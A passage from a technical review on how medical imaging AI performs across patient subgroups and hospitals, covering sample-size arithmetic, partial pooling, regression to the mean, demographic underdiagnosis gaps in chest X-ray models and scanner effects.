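| Kikuchi and colleagues | Japanese package inserts | 20 products | None by age, sex or ethnicity; scanner vendor 3 |

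Clinical trials provide little of the missing subgroup evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them, for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had one. According to a 2 Minute Medicine summary of this work, nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and race or ethnicity appeared in three.

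### What a missing table means

A result missing from the surveyed documents may still have been computed. A manufacturer may have given the regulator a full breakdown that never appeared in the public summary. Kikuchi and colleagues point out that the PMDA's review reports and manufacturers' white papers may contain details missing from the inserts. The surveys therefore measure what a hospital can easily read before it buys, which is only a lower limit on what manufacturers and regulators know.

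These surveys also can't show whether the published breakdowns are typical. If a company computes ten breakdowns and publishes only the most flattering one, its product still counts as having subgroup results.

A reader who has only the overall score can still work out how bad a subgroup's score might be. The worst case is that every error falls in that subgroup. For sensitivity, Walston and colleagues give the formula

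lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

where *S* is overall sensitivity and *x* is the subgroup's share of the patients. (Strictly, *x* should be its share of the diseased patients.) They apply it to a chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, with an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where women made up 47% of patients. The sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group with a 14% share, which is typical for Asian patients in the datasets they collected, the lower limit is zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or less. Nobody expects a product to fail so selectively. The calculation shows only how little an overall score guarantees to a small group.

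### How many patients a score needs

The usual margin of error for a sensitivity *p*, measured on *n* diseased patients, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a sensitivity of 0.85, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 30 diseased patients and about 4 points with 300. Cutting the margin to a third takes roughly ten times as many diseased patients.

Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the FDA summaries that stated one. If half of those 300 people are women and a fifth of the women have the disease, the estimate of sensitivity for women rests on 30 patients.

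Comparing two subgroups takes more data than estimating one, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each subgroup needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

diseased patients. For 0.90 against 0.80, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. If 10% of patients have the disease, the study needs 2,000 patients in each subgroup. If one of the subgroups makes up 14% of the people who come through the door, that means enrolling more than 14,000. To tell 0.90 from 0.85, the requirement rises to nearly 700 diseased patients per subgroup.

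With only 30 diseased patients in each subgroup, a study has about a one in five chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80. The observed difference has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant, so the study can detect the true 10-point gap only when chance inflates it by about 8 points or more.

Walston and colleagues tried a similar calculation on real data. They took 21 datasets that researchers had used to test tuberculosis software and checked whether each had at least 139 infected patients of each sex, assuming a sensitivity of 90%. Fourteen did not. This threshold is fairly generous, because it gives an estimate of 90% a margin of error of five points but doesn't ensure that a study can detect a 10-point gap between men and women. If the threshold were 200 and tuberculosis was equally common in both sexes, only one more dataset would fail.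 The remaining six are large, with between 2,800 and 24,000 patients.

### Precision in four published tables

Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline*, built software that sorts MRI series (sets of images from an examination) by type, for example by whether the patient had received a contrast agent. Its accuracy was 85.5% (95% interval 84.0% to 86.9%) on 2,272 series from Siemens scanners and 77.3% (59.1% to 90.9%) on 22 series from Toshiba scanners.

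An accuracy of 77.3% on 22 Toshiba series means the software got 17 right and five wrong. If it were as accurate on Toshiba images as on Siemens ones, it would get five or more wrong in about one in five samples of this size. Kujawa and colleagues call the Toshiba results "significantly lower", but they warn that the subgroup is very small.

The 22 Toshiba series could come from just one or two children, since the whole collection averages 26 series per child (18,181 series from 703 children). The printed interval would then be too narrow, because series from the same child are not independent.

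A different problem, overstated precision, appears in Takemura, Miyake and colleagues (2026), *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, which describes software that finds tumours at the front of the chest on CT. The test set was unusually diverse, with 164 patients from 121 hospitals that had supplied no training data, so it gives good evidence about average performance at new hospitals. However, the breakdown by scanner includes two vendors with six patients each. For one of them, Fujifilm, the table gives a sensitivity of 1.00 with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.00, which shows no uncertainty even though a sample of six leaves a great deal.

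The interval probably comes from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the patients in the study. If the software found every tumour in all six patients, every new sample will also show perfect detection, so the interval will have no width. Wilson's formula avoids this problem and gives an interval of 61% to 100% for six out of six.

The scanner rows are also inconsistent with the overall score, which should equal the average of the subgroup scores weighted by subgroup size. Takemura and colleagues report an overall mean Dice score of 0.82. The Dice score measures how much the software's outline of the tumour overlaps with the experts' outline, and 1 is a perfect match. The three tumour-size rows have a weighted average of 0.82, but the five scanner rows average about 0.855, so at least one scanner row must be wrong. Readers can run this check on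 any published table that includes the subgroup sizes.

Zheng and Zakaria (2026), in *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification*, tested software that outlines pneumonia in patients on ventilators. At a second hospital, the median Dice scores were 0.829 for 28 patients on GE scanners, 0.832 for 26 on Siemens and 0.850 for 23 on Philips. The differences were not significant (*P* = 0.617). Zheng and Zakaria call this "preliminary evidence of cross-scanner robustness" but caution that the subgroups are small.

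A non-significant result is evidence of robustness only if the study would probably have detected a difference that mattered. If we treat the medians as means, the reported test statistic implies that patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.065 for the difference between Philips and GE. The software's mean score fell by 0.026 between the first hospital and the second, so the data are compatible with a scanner effect more than twice as large as the effect of changing hospitals. To support a claim that scanners perform alike, the analysts would have to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the entire interval lies within that margin.

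The Japanese inserts have the same problem. One product detects lung nodules on CT, and its sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE scanners to 69% on Siemens and Canon scanners. Kikuchi and colleagues describe the vendor differences as substantial, but the study had 232 cases across four vendors. If each vendor supplied 58 cases with one nodule each, each sensitivity has a margin of error of about 12 points, and chance would usually produce a range wider than four points. The same insert lists 1.3 false alarms per patient on Canon scanners and 2.9 on Siemens. That difference is much harder to attribute to chance, although it could reflect different patients rather than different scanners.

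### Why the worst subgroup tends to look better on retesting

The more subgroups a table compares, the more likely it is that at least one difference will look significant by chance. With 20 independent subgroups each tested at the 5% level, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, the 64% given in section 1. Subgroups in real tables often overlap, since the same woman counts under her sex, her age and her scanner, so the true figure will differ somewhat. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require *P* < 0.0025 for each. Telling a sensitivity of 0.90 from one of 0.80 then takes about 375 diseased patients per subgroup instead of 200.

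Correcting the significance tests does not change the scores, and the most extreme scores are the least reliable. Suppose a program has a true sensitivity of 85% in each of ten subgroups, and a study tests it on 30 diseased patients from each. On average, the lowest of the ten scores will be 74% and the highest 94%, a gap of 20 points even though the true sensitivities are equal. If the manufacturer then tests the lowest-scoring subgroup again on new patients, the expected score is 85%, which looks like an 11-point improvement even though neither the program nor the patient population has changed.

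A subgroup comes last in a table partly because the program does worse on it and partly because its sample happened to contain hard cases. The program will still do worse on that subgroup in the next sample, but the cases probably won't be as hard, so the result will tend to improve. The best subgroup's result will tend to get worse for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

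Chance affects measured accuracy more in smaller subgroups. Kujawa and colleagues reported accuracy by scanner maker, magnet strength and country, and all eight subgroups with more than 500 series scored between 84.4% and 85.7%. The most extreme scores came from subgroups of 30 series or fewer. Toshiba scanners had the lowest (22 series), and Romania (90.5%, 21 series) and Italy (90.0%, 30 series) had the highest.

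Regression to the mean matters when people use a validation table to forecast which subgroup will do worst. If one subgroup in the ten-subgroup example had a true sensitivity of 75% and the other nine still had 85%, the weak subgroup would have the lowest score outright only about 42% of the time with 30 diseased patients per subgroup, and about 99% of the time with 300. A forecast based on small subgroups can therefore pick the wrong one even when the next hospital has identical patients and equipment. Comparing a validation table with later results first requires an estimate of how much the rankings would change by chance alone. Without that estimate, people may attribute an apparent decline or improvement to the new hospital when it came from noise in the old data.

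### Partial pooling

Analysts can correct for much of this by partial pooling, which moves each subgroup's score towards the average and moves the scores of small subgroups furthest. A simple version works as follows:

1. For each subgroup, compute the score and its sampling variance, *s*² = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is the variation that chance alone would cause.
2. Compute the average score over all subgroups, *m*.
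3. Estimate how much the subgroups truly differ. To do this, take the variance of the observed scores and subtract the average sampling variance. The remainder, *t*², is the variance of the true scores.
4. Compute the weight *w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²) for each subgroup. It is close to 1 for a large subgroup and close to 0 for a very small one.
5. Replace each score *y* with *m* + *w*(*y* − *m*).

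Suppose the average sensitivity is 85% and the true subgroup sensitivities have a standard deviation of 4 points. One subgroup has 30 diseased patients and an observed sensitivity of 70%. Using the average sensitivity to estimate the sampling variance, its weight is 16/(16 + 42.5), or 0.27, so its new estimate is 85 − 0.27 × 15, or about 81%. Another subgroup has 300 diseased patients and an observed sensitivity of 80%. Its weight is 0.79, and its new estimate is also about 81%. The best guess is therefore that the program does about equally well on both subgroups, despite the 10-point gap in the raw table. The estimate for the smaller subgroup is less certain, with a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with less than 4 for the larger one.

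When subgroups are combinations of attributes, a structured regression can use more of the available data. Section 1's example had 288 combinations of sex, age band, race and recording device, with about 17 diseased patients in each. The analyst models the log-odds of detecting the disease as the sum of one term for each of the four attributes and a small term for the particular combination, rather than estimating 288 sensitivities separately. Each attribute term is estimated from all the patients who share that attribute. Only the combination term depends on the 17 patients in that combination, and the model pools it towards zero. The estimate for Asian women over 80 on one device therefore uses data from all the Asian patients, all the women, all the patients over 80 and everybody on that device.

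Pooling makes estimates worse for subgroups that really are exceptional. If the program's true sensitivity is 65% in a subgroup with 30 diseased patients, the procedure above will on average report about 80%, removing three quarters of a real 20-point deficit. Pooling reduces the average error over all subgroups, but partly by understating the worst failures, the ones a safety reviewer most wants to find. The regression has the same weakness when a problem affects only one combination, such as older women on one device, because the main terms for age, sex and device can't represent it.

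The method also needs enough subgroups to estimate how much they truly differ. With only four scanner vendors, the estimate of that variation, *t*², is very imprecise. Pooling assumes that the analyst had no reason to expect worse performance in a particular subgroup. If a vendor's images are known to be noisier, the model should include noise as a predictor rather than pull that vendor's score towards the others.

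For these reasons, a manufacturer that publishes pooled estimates should print the raw counts beside them. Pooling better predicts what a second sample from the same source would show, but it can't correct for differences between that source and a new hospital.

### Small subgroups as a safety screen

The argument for publishing estimates from small subgroups, even though they are poor, is that they can serve as a safety screen. A safety screen is meant to catch disastrous failures rather than measure performance precisely, and such failures can show up in very few patients.

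In this example, a program has an overall sensitivity of 85%, and one subgroup has 15 diseased patients. The manufacturer decides beforehand that it will start an investigation if the program misses five or more of the 15. The table shows how often the program would miss that many for different true sensitivities in the subgroup.

| True sensitivity in the subgroup | Chance of five or more misses in 15 |
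|---|---|
| 85% | 6% |
| 75% | 31% |
| 40% | 99% |

The screen almost always catches a program that misses most cases of disease in a group. An investigation need not be expensive either, since it can begin by reviewing the missed cases and recruiting more patients from that group. The FDA's draft guidance allows for this use, since it requires statistical power only when a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup.

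Small subgroup results are also useful when pooled. Ten studies with 30 diseased patients each can be combined into a sample of 300, but only if they all publish their subgroup counts and tested the same version of the software at the same threshold. Walston and colleagues want more subgroup reporting largely so that researchers can pool studies. Yet they judge whether each dataset is big enough by itself, which is stricter than necessary because studies that are too small individually can be large enough together.

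People misread these results in both directions. In the example, a program with a sensitivity of 75% passes the screen more than two thirds of the time, and a buyer may take the pass as proof that the program is safe for that group. If a manufacturer screens 20 independent subgroups under the rule above, and the program works equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. A regulator that responded by narrowing the product's approved use would deprive patients of a program that works for them, and a developer that retrained the model to fix the apparent problem would be fitting it to noise.

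These objections are good reasons to check a small result before acting on it, but weak reasons to withhold it. A hospital that sees "10 of 15 detected" can tell how little evidence there is, but not if it sees only "67%" or an empty row. The manufacturer should publish the counts with an uncertainty interval, the rule it set in advance for when to investigate, and what it found when it followed up. A pass in a small subgroup shows only that the program probably doesn't miss most of the disease in that group, among patients like those tested.

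## Cross-hospital experiments: whether demographic gaps persist

The largest public chest X-ray collections contain hundreds of thousands of images, so researchers can compare women with men, or older patients with younger ones, with much less sampling noise than in most published subgroup tables. They can also train a model on one hospital's images and test it on another's. In these experiments, the models with the best overall AUROC at the first hospital usually have the best AUROC elsewhere too. The subgroups that fare worst are often the same at several hospitals, at least for age and sex. But the size of a gap can double or halve, and the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital often doesn't have a small gap at the next.

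### 3,456 models from one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, which has 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections: CheXpert from California, NIH and SIIM from Maryland, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. Each network had to recognize either fluid around the lungs (effusion), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or an image with nothing wrong ("No Finding").

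For each of the four tasks, the study covered four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined). It used six training algorithms, with 12 settings per algorithm and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 3,456 models (4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3). One algorithm was ordinary training. Two gave extra weight to small or badly served groups, two were designed to remove information about the patient's group from the network's internal features, and one averaged the network's weights during training.

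Yang and colleagues measured each gap between two groups, such as patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40, or White men and Black women. For the three diseases, they compared false-negative rates, the share of diseased patients whom the model misses. For the No Finding label, they compared false-positive rates, because a false positive there is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. Researchers call both errors underdiagnosis. In Boston, models trained in the ordinary way had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the age groups.

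Across the models, overall AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with overall AUROC on the external data for all 16 combinations of task and attribute, but the demographic gaps correlated strongly in only some. For effusion and age, the correlation between the internal and external gaps was 0.98, so a hospital could safely have chosen the model with the smallest gap in Boston. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of the 16 gap correlations, eight were 0.5 or more, three were positive but below 0.5, and five were negative.

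The correlation of −0.50 is less certain than it looks. Its *P* value of 0.0044 implies about 30 data points, although Yang and colleagues trained 216 models for each combination (presumably they averaged over seeds or left out weak models). With 30 points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.73 to −0.18, and it should be wider still because the models share training images. The result also narrowly misses the significance threshold of about 0.003 after correction for 16 tests. The correlation comes from only one external hospital, because CheXpert is the only external collection that records race. The study is therefore good evidence that a small gap doesn't dependably carry over, but weaker evidence that a small gap is a bad sign.

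### What a correlation across models tests

These correlations show whether a buyer can use results from the first hospital to pick the fairest of many models, but not whether one model's worst subgroup stays worst. Suppose three models miss more disease in young patients than in old ones, by 18, 20 and 22 points at the first hospital and by 22, 20 and 18 points at the second. The correlation is −1, yet young patients fare worse with every model at both hospitals, and no gap has moved by more than four points. If every model's gap instead grew by 30 points, the correlation would be 1 and the buyer would still choose the right model, but would badly underestimate its gap.

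Yang and colleagues trained a model in the standard way on CheXpert, a dataset from California, to recognize No Finding, then tested it in Boston. A false positive here means that the model called a sick patient healthy. On CheXpert, the false-positive rate was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Boston it was 3.2 points higher for women, a gap that subgroup results from CheXpert would not have predicted. Between the two sites, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding).

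*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, attributes the change to a shift in the operating point, the balance of sensitivity and specificity that the threshold produces. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset to maximize the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. The No Finding label applies to 10.0% of CheXpert images and 39.8% of Boston ones, and when a label is more common, maximizing F1 usually means applying it more freely. If they reset the threshold in Boston, that could have caused part of the increase in both sexes. If they kept the Californian threshold, sick patients' images or labels must differ between the two hospitals, because a pure prevalence shift can't change a false-positive rate.

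### Whether the same groups stay worst

The best-known evidence that demographic gaps persist comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). In it, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of three chest X-ray collections and another on all three combined, then compared how often each model called sick patients healthy.

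| Training and test data | Sex with most underdiagnosis | Age group with most underdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 |
| NIH | Men | Over 80 |
| All three combined | Women | Under 20 |

In Boston, the model also underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, more than others. The combined data contain the same images as the other rows, so only three collections provide independent evidence, and two of them agree. The NIH collection may differ because its hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying, because it uses different disease labels, or because only 37 of its test images of patients over 80 had the No Finding label. More importantly, each model was tested only on images from the source it was trained on. The study therefore shows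 that models trained at different hospitals can develop similar gaps, but it doesn't show whether a model's gap persists when that model is used at another hospital.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and their written reports rather than from disease labels. On the Boston images, it underdiagnosed women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more than others, and the disparities were consistent on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr. This is the better evidence that a subgroup table can show which groups will fare badly at other hospitals. Since the disparities were consistent on NIH too, the reversal that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw there may have come from training on NIH images rather than from testing on them.

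On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero had larger gaps than the average of three radiologists reading the same images. This is evidence against the idea that some groups' images are simply harder to read, although a difference in thresholds could also contribute. On PadChest, the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings, and the gap between women and men exceeded five points for 31. Some of these figures are unreliable. For example, the age gap for a breathing tube in the neck was 100 points, but only 163 images showed one, and probably few of those were of young adults.

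*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found lower performance in women than in men, and the lowest in patients under 40, in all three datasets (CheXpert, NIH and PadChest). It attributes the result for younger patients to their small share of the data. That explanation fits PadChest, where under-40s make up 6.3% of the data, better than NIH, where they make up 31.8%. Part of the evidence for the age gap is a low F1 score. Young patients generally have less disease, and F1 falls when disease is rare even if sensitivity and specificity don't change.

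The group with the worst results can depend on the metric, even at one hospital. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the share of patients classified as healthy who were actually ill. This share tended to be lower for women and younger patients than for men and older patients. Like PPV, it depends on prevalence, and illness is less common among younger patients.

### How much the size of a gap changes

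Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, reported demographic gaps for the same model at several hospitals. They trained a classifier on 66,760 Boston X-rays and measured the difference in AUROC between the best and worst of eight subgroups, which combined sex with age or sex with race. The table gives the gaps under ordinary training, in points on a 0-to-100 AUROC scale.

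| Gap between best and worst subgroup | Boston (internal) | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by sex and age | 11.0 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| Underdiagnosis, by sex and age | 61.4 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 60.3 |
| AUROC, by sex and race | 14.9 | 5.1 | No race data | No race data |
| Underdiagnosis, by sex and race | 26.0 | 12.3 | No race data | No race data |

From Boston to NIH, the gap between age and sex groups almost doubled in AUROC but almost halved in underdiagnosis. At PadChest, the underdiagnosis gap was nearly the same as in Boston, but the AUROC gap was much larger. Whether the gap persisted therefore depends on the metric. Sampling noise probably explains some of the variation. The Boston test set had only 7,584 images, which may have inflated the race gaps there.

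In the same paper, Moroianu and colleagues built RoentGen-v2, a generator of artificial chest X-rays, and used it to make 565,154 images balanced by sex and race. They trained a second classifier on these images before training it on the real Boston ones. In Boston, this reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 15.5% for age and sex groups and by 19.2% for race and sex groups. At the external hospitals, the reductions were between 18.7% and 22.9%. In this small test, a buyer who chose the model with the smaller underdiagnosis gap in Boston would also have had the smaller gap at the external hospitals.

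The AUROC gaps would have been less useful. In Boston, the two models' gaps were identical for race and sex groups and differed by only 5.5% for age and sex groups. Elsewhere, the second model's gap was 20% to 26% smaller in three comparisons and 6.8% larger in the fourth. One pair of models doesn't overturn the mixed correlations that Yang and colleagues found across thousands, but it suggests that an improvement from broader training data may carry over to other hospitals even where a small gap obtained through model selection does not.

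### Race gaps that appear only at the threshold

Race gaps in chest X-ray models seem to follow the pattern described in Section 1, where groups with equal AUROCs can have different error rates at a shared threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models on ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. Each model was a simple classifier on top of an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The team tested the 117 chest X-ray models separately on CheXpert and the Boston data, the two chest X-ray collections that record race.

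None of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 models had a significant difference in false-positive rate, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as one would expect if the models simply gave that group lower scores.

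The same pattern appeared in 299 further models, including some with untrained, randomly weighted encoders, so a particular encoder or training method is unlikely to be the cause. The practical advice is to examine each group's threshold before retraining a model to remove a gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had objected to separate thresholds because small groups give unreliable ones, the number of combinations grows quickly, and self-reported race has no sharp boundaries.

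Lotfinia and colleagues divided images from both hospitals into training and test sets, so the study did not test transfer to a new hospital. It is still relevant to forecasting because race gaps in error rates were common at both hospitals but differed in size. The median gap was twice as large at one hospital as at the other, and the number of models with a statistically significant gap also differed by a factor of two. The study also shows how pooling hospitals can make a subgroup table misleading. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian test patients came from California, so comparing the two groups in pooled data partly compares the hospitals.

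### Whether encoded demographics explain the gaps

A network trained only to find disease usually learns features that can also be used to predict a patient's age, sex or race. Yang and colleagues measured this in their 2024 study by freezing each trained network and training a small classifier to predict the attribute from the network's features. Models whose features predicted the attribute more accurately tended to have larger subgroup gaps on the Boston data, with correlations between 0.59 (pneumothorax and sex) and 0.82 ("No Finding" and age).

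One possible reason is shortcut learning. If older patients in the training data more often have enlarged hearts, a model can use signs of age to predict heart disease. It will then miss more disease in young patients, and relying on age may cause errors at a hospital where age and disease are related differently. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode age without using it as a shortcut.

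Their advice for choosing a model when no data from the new hospital are available has two steps:

1. Discard every model whose overall AUROC is more than 5% below that of the best ordinarily trained model.
2. From the rest, choose the model whose features reveal the least about the patient's group, rather than the one with the smallest gap.

The test covered 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Each comparison was between the chosen model's external gap and the smallest external gap that any of the models achieved. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least came closer to that minimum than choosing the model with the smallest internal gap. Of the six algorithms, DANN did best on average. It trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the features while training the main network to make that prediction fail.

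The *P* value for the advantage of choosing the model with the least demographic encoding over the one with the smallest gap is 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴, which exaggerates the evidence. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. Yang and colleagues apparently compared two sets of 1,000 averages, which they produced by resampling the 42 combinations. If so, the *P* value implies that a random average for the least-encoding rule beat a random average for the smallest-gap rule about 76% of the time. This favours the least-encoding rule but is far from conclusive. A paired comparison across the 42 combinations would be more informative.

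Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. If a disease is more common in older people, features that reveal the disease will also reveal something about age. A model whose features have the same distribution in both age groups must flag the same share of patients in each. If 20% of older and 5% of younger patients have the disease, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 15 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

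Parikh and colleagues also analyse a weaker condition, in which the features have the same distribution in both groups among diseased patients, and also among healthy patients. Sensitivity and specificity are then equal across groups. They stay equal if the disease becomes more or less common in either group, provided that diseased and healthy patients look the same as before. The stricter condition generally fails after such a change. On Dutch census data, imposing the stricter condition reduced AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised a measure of unequal error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. With the weaker condition, AUROC was 0.89 and the error-rate measure was 0.03.

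The weaker condition also has drawbacks. If one group's patients tend to have more severe disease, a model can meet the condition only by treating different degrees of severity as the same. Meeting it also generally prevents predicted risks from being accurate within each group.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues mostly chose among models that still encoded some demographic information, and among such models, strong encoding may be a sign that a model relies on shortcuts. Parikh and colleagues examined what happens when a method removes the information. They found that most well-known methods fail to remove it, and they suspect that this failure explains earlier reports of benefits. Under their theory, CDANN, the version of DANN that aligns groups separately among diseased and healthy patients, should produce the smallest gaps in error rates,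 but Yang and colleagues found that plain DANN did best. A buyer can use low encoding to break a tie between models with similar error rates, but shouldn't reject a model just because its features reveal a patient's age.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used encoding to explain why adding patients from a group to the training data sometimes doesn't help that group. They retrained models on data in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, with the total number of images fixed. In the Boston data, a model for detecting effusion did equally well on old patients whether or not its retraining data included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none from that source.

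Their explanation is that a group's share of the training data matters when the original model's features separate that group clearly from others. If the features mix old and young patients, what the model learns from one group applies to the other. They proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained, and found the expected correlation in experiments. Developers could therefore check how clearly the features separate a group before paying to collect more data from it. The experiments varied the training data rather than the hospital, so they don't directly show whether separation predicts which gaps will persist at a new hospital.

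### Tracing a failure with causal graphs

Another approach is to work out what changed between two hospitals. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) did this in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* for a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia, counting an answer as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the US test data, small enough that a reader of the subgroup table would have considered the model fair, but it was 12.86 points in Colombia.

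To find out why, they drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Age and sex affect which skin condition a person has and how the skin looks, and the condition affects the photograph. They then asked which parts of the graph had changed:

1. For each variable, such as the condition, they identified its direct causes in the graph, here age and sex.
2. They weighted the patients from both countries so that these causes had the same distribution in each.
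3. They compared the variable itself. Any remaining significant difference suggested that the move between countries had changed it directly.

Without step 2, a higher rate of an age-related condition in Colombia might only reflect older patients. Everything tested had changed. Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40. After weighting, three of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency, and the images also differed. For example, among older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. It combines a mix shift with changes within subgroups, so the theory gives no reason to expect the gap to stay the same.

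Their other example came from a single hospital system, where a model used health records from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay for more than three days. They trained it on patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 patients from two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, so the general-unit results predicted its size. But they did not predict how the age groups ranked. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served worse in the general units and among those it served better in the cardiac units. If the Boston classifier's worst groups stayed the same, its gaps showed the opposite pattern, changing in size but not in ranking. The gap between women and men grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units.

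The tests again found a compound shift, this time in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. The likely common cause was the reason for admission, which the model's data did not include. A table based on recorded attributes can also understate the gaps. In chest X-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger differences in accuracy between subgroups identified by an algorithm than between subgroups defined by the records.

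### Why existing fixes did not apply

Correcting the age gap before release widened it in the new setting. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it grew by more than half, to 11.4 points, because the adjustment compensated for a pattern of errors that was different there. A subgroup table made from the general units after the correction would have shown a much smaller age gap and missed the increase in the cardiac units.

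In theory, a correction made at the first hospital is guaranteed to carry over mainly when only the mix of demographic groups changes. Another method keeps only the inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable between the two places, but it can't handle a direct change in the outcome, such as the different frequencies of skin conditions in Colombia. In the intensive-care example, the causal graph contained no input that the method could safely keep. Choosing inputs also makes little sense for photographs, because a single pixel has no fixed medical meaning. Other methods adapt the model to each new hospital, but they need labelled cases from that hospital and produce a different model for each one.

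More recent work extends this approach but still needs data from the new setting. Jones and Glocker propose treating every fairness problem as a distribution shift. An expert decides which paths in the causal graph are unfair, and the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without those paths. This defines the goal precisely, but the expert still has to draw the right graph. The SHIFT test, published by Singh and colleagues in 2025, also needs outcomes from the new hospital.

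Schrouff and colleagues therefore advise developers to collect data early from the hospitals they expect to use the model. Even a modest sample can reveal a shift that makes the original subgroup table unreliable. Finding no shift is less informative, because the sample may be too small to detect one.

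## Equipment and anatomy tests

Of all the differences between hospitals, equipment is the easiest to check in advance, because a hospital knows which scanners it owns and can look for them in the subgroup table. Most of the good evidence comes from breast screening. AI programs there have ranked women well on several kinds of machine, but recalled far more women on some machines than on others. (Recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests.)

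### How a scanner changes the image

*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mammography machine produces an image. The voltage and the metals in the X-ray tube and filter determine the beam's energy, and therefore the contrast between tissues. The detector affects sharpness and noise. A lower dose makes the image noisier, and two hospitals may run the same model of machine at different doses.

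Software then corrects for faulty detector elements. The result has too wide a range of brightness for the human eye, so the manufacturer's post-processing software compresses the range and may sharpen edges or remove noise. Manufacturers update this software from time to time, and some adjust it to suit local radiologists. CT and MRI also require reconstruction, in which an algorithm calculates the image from the scanner's raw measurements. The hospital's protocol, such as one for faster MRI scans, determines how much raw data the algorithm has.

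A new scanner's image processing can change what a pattern indicates. By the definitions in section 1, this is an outcome shift, although people usually describe a new scanner as a covariate shift. For example, cysts tend to have sharp edges and cancers fuzzy ones. If new software sharpens every edge, a sharp edge becomes weaker evidence of a cyst, even though nobody's diagnosis has changed.

A hospital's machine may be a type the AI's manufacturer tested, a tested type whose software has since changed, or an untested type. Subgroup tables cover only tested types and often identify them only by the machine's maker.

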